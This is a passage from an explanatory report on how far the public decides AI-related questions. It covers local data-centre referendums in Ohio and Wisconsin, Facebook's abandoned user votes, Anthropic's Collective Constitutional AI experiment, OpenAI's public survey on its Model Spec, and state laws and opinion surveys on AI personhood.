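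Secrecy also angered people. A researcher at the think tank Policy Matters Ohio said in WOSU's *Liberty Township residents will get to weigh in on future data centers* (2026) that many Ohio local governments have signed non-disclosure agreements about data centres. Residents often learned about a project only after officials had discussed it for months. Some voters may therefore have been objecting to how the decision was made, and might have accepted the same data centre after an open process.

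The industry's main argument is financial. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation credited data centres with more than $1 billion in state and local tax revenue in 2024, although only $260 million of this was direct, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). But Ohio's tax breaks for data centres cost $1.5 billion in 2025, according to The Center Square's *Cleveland group supports data centers; tax breaks cost $1.5B in 2025*. Neither figure is conclusive, because the larger revenue figure includes indirect effects that depend on the model used, and the cost of the tax breaks rests on the assumption that companies would have built in Ohio without them. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association took a middle position. Its energy director said the state should not "slam the door" on investment but that "frustration like this does not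 come out of nowhere" (Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026)).

A national poll that Miller cites found that more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Because the poll combined the two, it can't show how many were thinking about their electricity bill and how many about AI.

### Grove City and Janesville

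Voters in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, and in Janesville, a former car-making city in Wisconsin, gave themselves the final decision on large projects but did not ban data centres.

Grove City's Issue 28 was an initiative to amend the city charter. According to Bonatesta, a development now needs voters' approval if it covers more than 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The amendment also set enforceable standards for a project's effect on the community. Geniusz (2026) reported in *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development* that Headwaters, a Texas developer, wanted to build at least six server warehouses in Grove City. The campaigners put the site at more than 300 acres.

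Opponents argued that the amendment could also hurt growth unrelated to data centres, and the thresholds lend some support to this. Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and 500,000 gallons of water a day would supply about 1,700. Trenton's planned data centre would have fitted 250 megawatts on 140 acres, and at that density 20 megawatts takes up only about 11 acres. The electricity limit would therefore cover nearly every large data centre, and the 50-acre limit would mainly add warehouses, factories and housing estates. None of the thresholds depends on what the computers do, so a data centre for training a frontier model would face the same vote as one for storing photographs.

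According to Matter News, the Grove City council had already passed its own moratorium, so voters and councillors both favoured restrictions. The amendment mainly protects the restriction from future councils, which can let a moratorium lapse but generally cannot change a charter without voters' approval. By June, the online fundraiser of Protect Grove City, the group behind the amendment, had raised only $485 from seven donors. This excludes any money raised later or elsewhere, and there is no comparable figure for the group's opponents.

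In Janesville the dispute was over one city-owned site, where General Motors made vehicles from 1919 to 2008. In February 2026 the council was considering a proposal from Viridian Partners for an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus with 11 buildings, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). The project had collapsed by the time people voted. For projects that would cost more than $450 million, the initiative requires voters' approval before the city can lease, sell or transfer the land, or approve its development. If voters reject a project, any new plan for the site needs another vote.

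The measure passed with 62.8% of the vote. In *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026), Cathy Erdman, who volunteered for the campaign supporting it, said it made local government more accountable. Business groups replied that the site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup and that requiring a referendum would drive investors away. Their worry is reasonable, because a developer would have to pay for detailed plans before learning whether voters would accept them, and a car factory could cross the $450 million threshold as easily as a data centre. But the site had stood empty for almost two decades without such a rule, so something else had kept investors out.

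### What elected bodies had decided

In a few places, the council and the voters decided the same question. Wilmington had rezoned four pieces of land from residential to industrial use for a proposed $6 billion data centre, and voters rejected all four changes. The village of Ashville had agreed terms with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas power plant on village land, and voters rejected the terms. In Clarksville, voters supported the council's decision.

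These comparisons exaggerate the gap between councils and voters, because residents rarely demand a vote on a decision they like. Some elected bodies rejected data centres without a popular vote. Pataskala's council in Ohio rejected a site plan, according to The Reporting Project's *Pataskala residents cheer city council vote to reject site plan*. DeForest, a village near Madison, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion project although its developer had offered wider-ranging community investments and protections than any developer before it, as Kertscher (2026) reported in *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*. Other councils looked for a compromise. Columbus's council preferred regulation to the moratorium that many residents at a public hearing wanted (WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026)).

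Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, communities then turned to the ballot. Three Maine towns approved their own moratoriums in November.

Some councils tried to prevent a vote. Ashville refused to forward a petition to election officials, arguing that its data centre deal was emergency legislation, until the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ordered it to (WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers* (2026)). Trenton's council, which had granted its data centre a 15-year tax abatement of 75%, also refused a petition, and the same court ordered a special election (Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026)). Residents who could find a lawyer were therefore much better able to use their right to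 an initiative.

The threat of a vote can also leave a town with less regulation than before. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against an ordinance on data centres because they thought it was too weak. The council voted 4 to 2 to repeal it instead of holding a referendum. The mayor said that waiting for the referendum would have suspended the rules for five months, while the council could pass new ones immediately after a repeal.

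### Do local bans reduce computing capacity?

If a town refuses a data centre, the developer can look for another town. The Greater Cleveland Partnership, a business group, argues that bans don't protect communities and only shift investment. However, MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that the effects on AI capacity could be substantial.

Both can be right, depending on how many towns refuse. Suppose 100 towns have suitable sites and developers need 20 of them. If 30 towns refuse, developers can still build all the planned capacity. If 90 refuse, only ten sites remain and developers can build only half of it. Local bans would therefore have little effect on total capacity until they became very common, and then each further ban would reduce it.

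So far the United States looks closer to the first case. Ohio has more than 900 cities and villages, and Ohioans passed 11 full or partial bans in November. Licking County, which includes Heath and Pataskala, already has 49 data centres in operation, under construction or approved. But a large data centre needs a strong grid connection, which far fewer than 900 places can offer. Developers who lose a good site may also have to pay more or wait longer for the next one. After the refusal in Pataskala, a lawyer for Aligned Data Centers said the company would "reflect and regroup". It is too early to tell where the projects that lost in November will go.

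When a vote blocks a data centre in one town, the noise and demand for water can move to another, and developers have a reason to prefer towns where residents are badly organised or have no right to a vote. In Independence, Missouri, opponents of tax incentives for a data centre filed a petition for a referendum, but the city said its charter didn't allow one and a judge agreed in March.

Frontier developers may be the hardest companies for a town to constrain, because they can train a model wherever they find enough electricity, while a service that answers users' questions benefits from having servers reasonably near them. Bans on data centres above 25 megawatts cover the very large sites that frontier training usually needs, but they would slow training only if they applied in most of the places where a developer could build. This is why proposals to limit frontier AI are usually national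 or global.

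## Public input into the rules that AI models follow

Blocking a data centre gives a town no influence over how AI models behave. Developers set the rules for their models. Some have asked the public for advice, but no leading developer has let a popular vote settle the rules. The one large experiment in letting users vote on a technology company's rules was at Facebook, which held three votes between 2009 and 2012 and then abolished the voting system.

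### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and users protested because they thought the company was claiming ownership of what they posted. Facebook (2009) responded by announcing that users would comment on drafts of its governing documents and then vote on them, and that the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Later changes would also go to a vote if they attracted enough comments. The scheme did not cover products, so users had a say in the terms for using a new feature but not in whether Facebook launched it.

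In April 2009, about 600,000 of Facebook's 200 million users voted, and nearly three-quarters preferred the new documents. The result would have been binding only with about 60 million votes, roughly a hundred times as many (Ortutay 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). Facebook adopted the documents anyway, since the voters had agreed with it. Turnout was low partly because the old and new texts were so similar that working out the difference took about an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook had advertised the vote across the site in several languages, though one of the original protesters blamed poor publicity (ITPro, *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*).

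The company said it would consider lowering the threshold, but it was still 30% when users voted twice more in 2012. The June figures below come from Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and the December figures come from *Our Site Governance Vote* by Schrage (2012), then Facebook's head of communications.

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
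| April 2009 | 200 million | About 600,000 | 0.3% | About 75% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them and ended voting |

The December changes included an end to user voting. Users had to accept or reject the whole package, which also covered data and privacy settings, so nobody can tell how many of the 589,141 opponents wanted to keep their vote and how many disliked something else.

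Facebook had a billion users, so its 30% quorum required 300 million voters, more than twice the number who had voted in the American presidential election a month earlier. Reaching it in the seven days allowed would have taken almost 500 votes a second, day and night. Actual turnout was about 1/450 of the requirement. In Italy, opponents of a change have to organise a boycott to defeat it by quorum, but Facebook's vote missed its quorum through ordinary indifference.

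A quorum that users could realistically have met would have let a small minority decide for everyone. At 0.05%, the December vote would have been binding, and about 335,000 people could have decided for a billion. The voters were probably not typical users either. Had users been evenly split, opponents could still have won 88% of the vote by being about seven times as likely to vote as supporters, and angry users are much more likely than contented ones to look for a ballot about a data policy. Facebook therefore had a fair point that the result was poor evidence of what its users wanted, but the threshold it had chosen made every possible result advisory.

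Facebook gave other reasons for ending the votes. Schrage wrote in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the system encouraged users to post many comments instead of useful ones, because a set number of comments triggered a vote. This is plausible, since a campaign can ask thousands of people to paste the same sentence. Schrage had also argued in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012) that regulators now held the company to account. Facebook had by then agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and in 2019 the commission fined it $5 billion for breaking that settlement. Regulation had not made Facebook comply, but it allowed the company to be fined, which the votes never did.

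### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Researchers can avoid the turnout problem by choosing a sample of people and paying them to take part. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, did this in a 2023 experiment. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned the views of 1,002 Americans into a constitution for an AI model, and they are unusually open about the choices they made.

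The experiment built on a training method called Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge picks. The older approach relied on many separate judgements by paid workers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a written list of principles is easier for outsiders to read and argue about. The public can also vote on such a list.

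A survey company recruited American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not track. The researchers excluded anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public. AI models would still affect those people, who might have been more suspicious of them.

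**Collecting statements.** Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

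Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by deleting duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant entries, and rewrote some that were badly phrased. Most of these decisions were probably uncontroversial, but the moderators also deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Whether an AI system should inform on its users is a serious question of values, and models that can send emails could now do it.

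**Measuring agreement.** The researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by voting pattern, one nearly twice as large as the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. This measure, called group-aware consensus, penalises statements that one group dislikes. For example, a statement backed by 98% of the large group and 70% of the small group would have the support of about 88% of all participants but score only 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. A statement backed by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and rank higher, although fewer people support it.

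Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted documents of similar length because they were not changing the training method. The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so many statements probably fell close to the cutoff, and chance may have decided whether some were included. On average, a surviving statement received at most about 140 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, the estimate for that group could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

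Staff split the statements into separate ideas, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions for the judge. "AI should be respectful" became the example quoted above. Merging affected how much each idea counted, because repeating an idea gives it extra weight in training. The standard constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. The researchers removed such repetition from the public version, reasoning that people often submit similar ideas without having seen each other's.

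The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's standard one by roughly half. It placed more emphasis on being impartial, being easy to understand and the needs of people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's mostly described behaviour to avoid.

Participants agreed more than one might expect from American politics. On the typical statement, the gap between those who agreed and those who disagreed was about 75 percentage points, for example 80% to 5% with the rest passing. But most of the statements were general, and two people who both want an AI model to be impartial can still disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is impartial. The process also didn't ask people to rank the principles, which left the trained model to resolve conflicts between, say, honesty and friendliness.

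### Did the public's model behave differently?

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so differences between the models should come from the constitutions. Raters also compared each model with Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product at the time. The researchers used these preferences to calculate each model's Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head results, as in chess.

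| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |

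Letting the public write the principles therefore did not make the model noticeably less capable. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent on harmlessness too, although the standard model's lead was just large enough to be statistically significant. That lead was small, at 22 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, raters would prefer the standard model in about 53% of comparisons.

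The bias test measures how often a model relies on a stereotype when a question has too little information to answer. The largest improvement was on disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the staff who chose the tests had no way to check most of the other principles directly.

On a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls, the public model was two to three points less representative than the standard model for every political group. This is probably because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give opinions more often, which made its answers less like the public's. The public model was more willing to take a position on factual disputes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, whereas the standard model refused to answer.

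These examples suggest that the text influenced the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles. Nobody had yet investigated this for any specific principle when *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and test constitutions, appeared early that year. OpenAI has since published test scenarios that check its models against each section of its own rules, and it says that production models still don't fully follow them (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A popular vote on a constitution would decide the text, but voters would need tests like these to find out whether the model had changed as they wanted.

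### What developers do now

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, how its models should behave. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers based on the Spec, and found that participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time.

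That figure probably slightly overstates how well the Spec matches people's preferences. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's account suggests but does not state, random rankings would agree half the time. The model that interpreted the Spec was also trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured popular answers even where the text didn't require them. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

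OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce these disagreements. A researcher who read the responses proposed some changes, and an AI model drafted and tested others automatically. Staff reviewed the proposals, and one change they adopted revised the rule on political persuasion. According to a consultancy's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general" persuasive content, and the new text allows content for a broad audience regardless of which politician, party or campaign it concerns.

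The same summary lists two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards. The public's views therefore mostly clarified OpenAI's existing rules, and had much less effect where they conflicted with its judgement. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not go back to ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

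OpenAI normally changes the Spec through an internal process. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group of senior staff from different departments approves the final version. Public comments are one of several sources of proposals.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its staff wrote the document, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author, and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Anthropic did not repeat the 2023 exercise with a sample of the public. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it had used only one clause of the public's 2023 principles to train a model that it released.

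Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, before using it in training. The draft ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal, an education technology magazine. Microsoft plans to use a revised version from 2027, so outsiders have some time to object, but the company will decide which objections to accept.

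### How much power each process hands over

The Democracy Levels framework, devised by Ovadya and colleagues, rates public power on a scale from 0, where a company decides alone, to 5, where the public also controls how decisions are made. The scale is useful here because companies describe very different arrangements as public input. In the table, the ratings for Collective Constitutional AI and the Meta schemes come from Ovadya and colleagues, while the others are based on their definitions.

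| Process | Who took part | Who had the final say | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook votes, 2009–2012 | Any active user | Users if 30% voted, otherwise Facebook | 4 on paper, 1 in practice |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | The researchers | 1 |
| Meta's Community Forums on AI | Groups meant to represent the public | Meta | 1 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts | Appointed members | The Board | 4 |
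| Meta's Oversight Board, on general policy | Appointed members | Meta | 1 |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI staff | 1 |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Staff, outside experts and Claude models | Anthropic staff | 0 |

Small commitments would have moved some of these processes up the scale. If Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the public's statements and why it could reject them, its experiment might have reached level 2. A promise to adopt the result would have made it level 3.

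A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether a process is good enough for the power it receives, which depends on whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. The Oversight Board scores high for power, but Meta did not design it to represent anybody. Facebook's votes were open to everyone, but few voters can have understood the documents. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI were more representative, but they voted on statements without having to defend a view to someone who disagreed. If their votes had been binding, Anthropic would have had to follow opinions that many people had formed in a few seconds.

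The framework also lets a company give the public different amounts of power over different decisions, or bind itself only for a limited time. For example, a company could let a public process set the rules on political persuasion for two years and keep control of everything else.

Both camps in this debate suspect companies of using public participation for publicity. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call consultation without real power "participation-washing". They argue that people have a right to help govern AI, partly because AI models are trained on text and data that the public produced. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, mention a similar charge, "democracy-washing", but set it aside to ask whether AI tools serve democratic values. They conclude that language models can help people find information and argue, but should not be used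 in formal decisions.

Their objection applies to the part of OpenAI's process in which a model drafted rules from people's rankings. Such tools can do well on their own measures. In one experiment that Lazar and Manuali describe, a language model wrote statements on abortion policy to represent participants, and 84% said their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. But someone who loses because of how a model summarised a thousand opinions has no way to check the result comparable to counting the ballots in an ordinary vote.

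### Should the public decide?

One argument for giving the public more power is that a few dozen employees now choose the default behaviour of models that hundreds of millions of people use. These employees have commercial interests, most of them live in the same few cities, and users can't remove them. Supporters of company control answer that users can switch products and governments can regulate. Switching offers little protection if competing models follow similar rules, or if an employer or phone maker chooses the model. Regulation can work, but Ovadya and colleagues argue that it often moves more slowly than the companies, and that a single government can't cover a product sold worldwide.

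A vote can turn majority prejudice into a rule. An electorate like those that banned same-sex marriage in 2004 might have told a model to treat gay relationships as wrong, and a model that followed this rule would repeat it in millions of private conversations. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the collective process is a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus protects minorities better than a simple count, but only if they form a distinct group of voters. If a minority makes up 5% of each of two groups, a principle it opposes can still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 when everyone else approves. A list of rights that no vote could override would protect such minorities better. The standard constitution already drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court reviews a model's constitution, so the company would have to enforce the limits on itself.

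Deciding who votes is just as difficult. The 1,002 participants in 2023 were all American, but people in many countries use Claude. If the participants had written Claude's actual rules, a Nigerian user would have had to live with American views on religion or free speech. That user now lives with the views of Anthropic's staff, though, so an American vote would still be somewhat more democratic than no vote. A vote of all users would favour countries with many users. If 80% of 200 million users in one country and 40% of 100 million in another want a rule, it passes with 67% of the vote, against the wishes of most users in the second country.

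One alternative to a single set of rules is to let users choose. OpenAI lets users change many of its models' defaults, and has raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults based on different values. If users can decide how blunt or formal a model should be, nobody needs to vote on it. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a public decision is strongest when a model's behavior harms people other than the user, when people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Unlike a rule about swearing, which meets none of these conditions, a rule about political persuasion meets all three, because voters can't opt out of an election that other people's chatbots have influenced.

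This causes a problem for surveys that ask people to rank individual answers. A participant who sees one tailored political message may reasonably find it helpful without seeing the effect of ten million such messages. OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution about its results. Participants are therefore least able to judge the rules that most need a public decision, unless they first learn about the wider consequences. They could do that in a citizens' assembly, as participants did in the Irish one on abortion, but probably not in a quick online vote.

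It is also unclear how much people want to take part. In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's series of online discussions and surveys, 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions about community decisions. Nearly 49% said a main obstacle to having a say was that their view would not change anything. About 77% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI system sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. Only 3.7% wanted an AI system to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and all had internet access, so these figures don't represent the world's population. People also tend to overstate their willingness to participate. But Facebook's users had good reason to think voting was pointless, since the company could ignore any result they could realistically produce.

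Rules for AI models can change faster than a popular vote could be held, which limits what a vote could cover. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behaviour the company wants from its models up to about three months ahead, and OpenAI revises it as new products appear. A rule on how an AI agent should handle a user's passwords might be out of date before the campaign ended. General principles last longer but settle fewer specific questions. Earlier research that *C3AI* cites found that a few general principles can make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones are better for controlling the details of its behaviour. Voters could more easily decide who may change the rules, how much notice the public must get, and which changes need public consent.

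## Whether AI systems have moral status: laws, surveys and proposed panels

No electorate has yet voted on whether AI systems have moral status or legal personhood. Several American state legislatures have decided the legal question without a popular vote, and AI companies have started making their own rules about how people may treat their models.

One popular vote has touched on AI moral status indirectly. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, approved an initiative that gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state representative responded with a bill to outlaw legal status for nonhuman things, including AI, weather and atmospheric gases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay critical of such laws. Although the dispute was about a river, the bill included AI because its wording came from a Utah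 law.

### State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have proposed laws of this kind, and four states have passed one, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Of the four, Idaho and Utah prohibit AI personhood outright, while North Dakota's legislators dropped a proposed prohibition and passed a general definition of "person", according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Tennessee's law is also a definition, according to a summary by FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* and Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) give the sponsors' reasons for the North Dakota and Tennessee laws.

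| State | What the law does | Sponsor's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Forbids personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" | Farming and the use of natural resources |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Defines "person" for the purposes of state law | Groups such as the World Economic Forum weakening legislatures |
| Utah, 2024 | Forbids courts, agencies, councils and the legislature to grant or recognise personhood in AI, animals, land, water and other things | Environmentalists using personhood as a weapon |
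| Tennessee, 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" | Robot chief executives, chatbots running for office, deaths linked to AI companions |

Idaho's House passed its law against AI personhood by 50 to 17, Utah's by 58 to 11 and Tennessee's by 93 to 2. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. Republicans aren't the only ones proposing these laws. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is proposing one for Kentucky, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

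Legislators heard almost nothing about whether AI systems can feel. In Idaho the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee about an orangutan that had supposedly brought its personhood to Florida from abroad, and a planned Texas brothel that was preparing to give robots workers' rights. Liebman calls such examples apocryphal. In Utah six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, and the testimony Liebman describes was about the Great Salt Lake. One cited a poll in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. The legislature may therefore have gone against majority opinion on the lake, but nobody had asked Utahns about AI.

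The Idaho hearings show one advantage that a legislature has over an initiative, which is that drafting mistakes are easier to fix. The first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably covered human beings and companies. Nichols returned with a corrected version within a week. Initiative campaigners who found such a mistake after collecting signatures would usually have to start again or put the faulty text to voters.

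Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than any law already passed. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. It would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to prevent people from blaming their AI systems for harm that the people themselves caused, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image.

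Ohio's House Bill 469 had three hearings in late 2025. Besides Claggett, the witnesses came from an AI policy group, an AI company, a technology trade association, a cybersecurity centre and a group that campaigns for medical freedom. None represented an organisation that studies consciousness. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

Claggett's concern about blame is reasonable, but the bill's declaration about sentience does not address it. Other sections make owners and users responsible for harm and void any attempt to hold an AI system liable, and they would work equally well without the declaration.

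In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a form of "electronic personality" for advanced robots, partly so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), later official documents have instead warned against treating AI as human.

The American laws seem to rest on the view that only human beings count as persons for their own sake. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. An early embryo can't feel anything, so these legislators aren't using sentience as their test. A voter who shares their view would probably oppose AI personhood whatever scientists discovered.

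The Regulatory Review's main criticism is that none of the laws or bills expires or requires a review of new evidence. It proposes either a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew the ban, or a clause requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. The essay also warns that officials may treat the question as closed. It compares the laws with a 1996 restriction on federal gun research, after which funding fell by 96% although Congress had not banned the research. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is loose because the AI laws don't address research funding.

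Any of the four legislatures could repeal its law by an ordinary vote, and voters in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah could also do so by initiative. Repeal seems unlikely soon, since the bills have met almost no organised opposition, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on them.

### What surveys suggest about a vote

The best-known survey on the subject is AIMS, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes towards nonhuman minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three rounds, which covered 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five thought that some AI system was already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. About 38% agreed with granting legal rights to sentient AI, hardly more than the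 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Support for banning sentient AI was much higher, at 69%.

*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports an Institute for Law and AI survey of 1,061 American adults on legal questions about sentient AI. Respondents were told to assume that sentient AI existed, but only 33% thought it included at least some "persons", and 35% thought it should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Those were the lowest figures for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included animals, the environment and people who won't be born for a century.

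The word "person" probably confused respondents, though. Only 54% said that corporations included any persons, although American law already treats corporations as persons. About 9% didn't say this even about human beings in their own country. A ballot measure on "AI personhood" would partly measure how voters understand the word.

The same respondents also rated how much the law should protect each group's welfare, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average for sentient AI was 50, about twice the 24 they thought it received at present. A campaigner could truthfully cite this survey as evidence that two-thirds of Americans reject AI personhood, or that Americans want to double the legal protection of sentient AI.

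Other studies show similar swings. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. About 67% scored it above 1, whereas one in five AIMS respondents believed that some AI was sentient. Most of those 67% presumably meant "possibly", which a yes-or-no question does not allow.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
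| Is any current AI system sentient? | US adults, 2023 | About 20% yes |
| How capable of experience is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 300 US adults, 2023 | 67% above the minimum |
| Should sentient AI have legal rights? | US adults, 2023 | 38% agreed |
| Do "persons" include some sentient AI? | 1,061 US adults | 33% agreed or leaned that way |
| How much should the law protect sentient AI, from 0 to 100? | 1,061 US adults | Average of 50 |
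| Would you sign a petition for robot rights? | 167 students | 46% yes |
| Should sentient AI be banned? | US adults, 2023 | 69% agreed |

Support also depends on the right in question. Anthis and colleagues describe an experiment by Lima and colleagues, who asked about 1,400 people about eleven possible rights for AI. Participants tended to oppose most of them, including free speech and the right to make contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment. Support rose after the researchers corrected common misconceptions, and it rose most when they gave examples of nonhumans that already have rights. A campaign could therefore move opinion in either direction, depending on which facts voters heard first.

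A measure granting general legal rights to AI would probably lose. Support starts at 38%, and true support is probably lower because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Support for Swiss initiatives on animals also fell during the campaigns. A ban on cruelty to AI systems might pass if it exempted ordinary use. A ban on creating sentient AI might be the easiest to pass, because it appeals both to people who worry about AI suffering and to people who worry about AI power, but it would work only if someone could tell which designs would be sentient. All these forecasts rest on surveys. The AIMS surveys are at least three years old, and far more people now talk to AI systems every day.

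The result of a vote on a declaration like Ohio's is harder to predict. In the AIMS survey, 24% of Americans thought AI could never be sentient, 38% thought it could, and the rest weren't sure, according to Lucius Caviola's *AI rights will divide us*. Ohio's bill would put the belief of that 24% into law, but voters could still approve it if the campaign focused on stopping companies from escaping blame.

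The public and AI researchers make similar forecasts about AI with subjective experience. In a survey by Caviola and his colleagues, 582 AI researchers gave a median 25% chance that such AI would exist by 2034, and the public gave 30%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check either group's answer, so both could be wrong in the same way. Philosophers are divided on whether future AI could be conscious. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that it could and 27% rejected it, while only about 3% thought that any system of the time was conscious.

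### Self-interest and attachment

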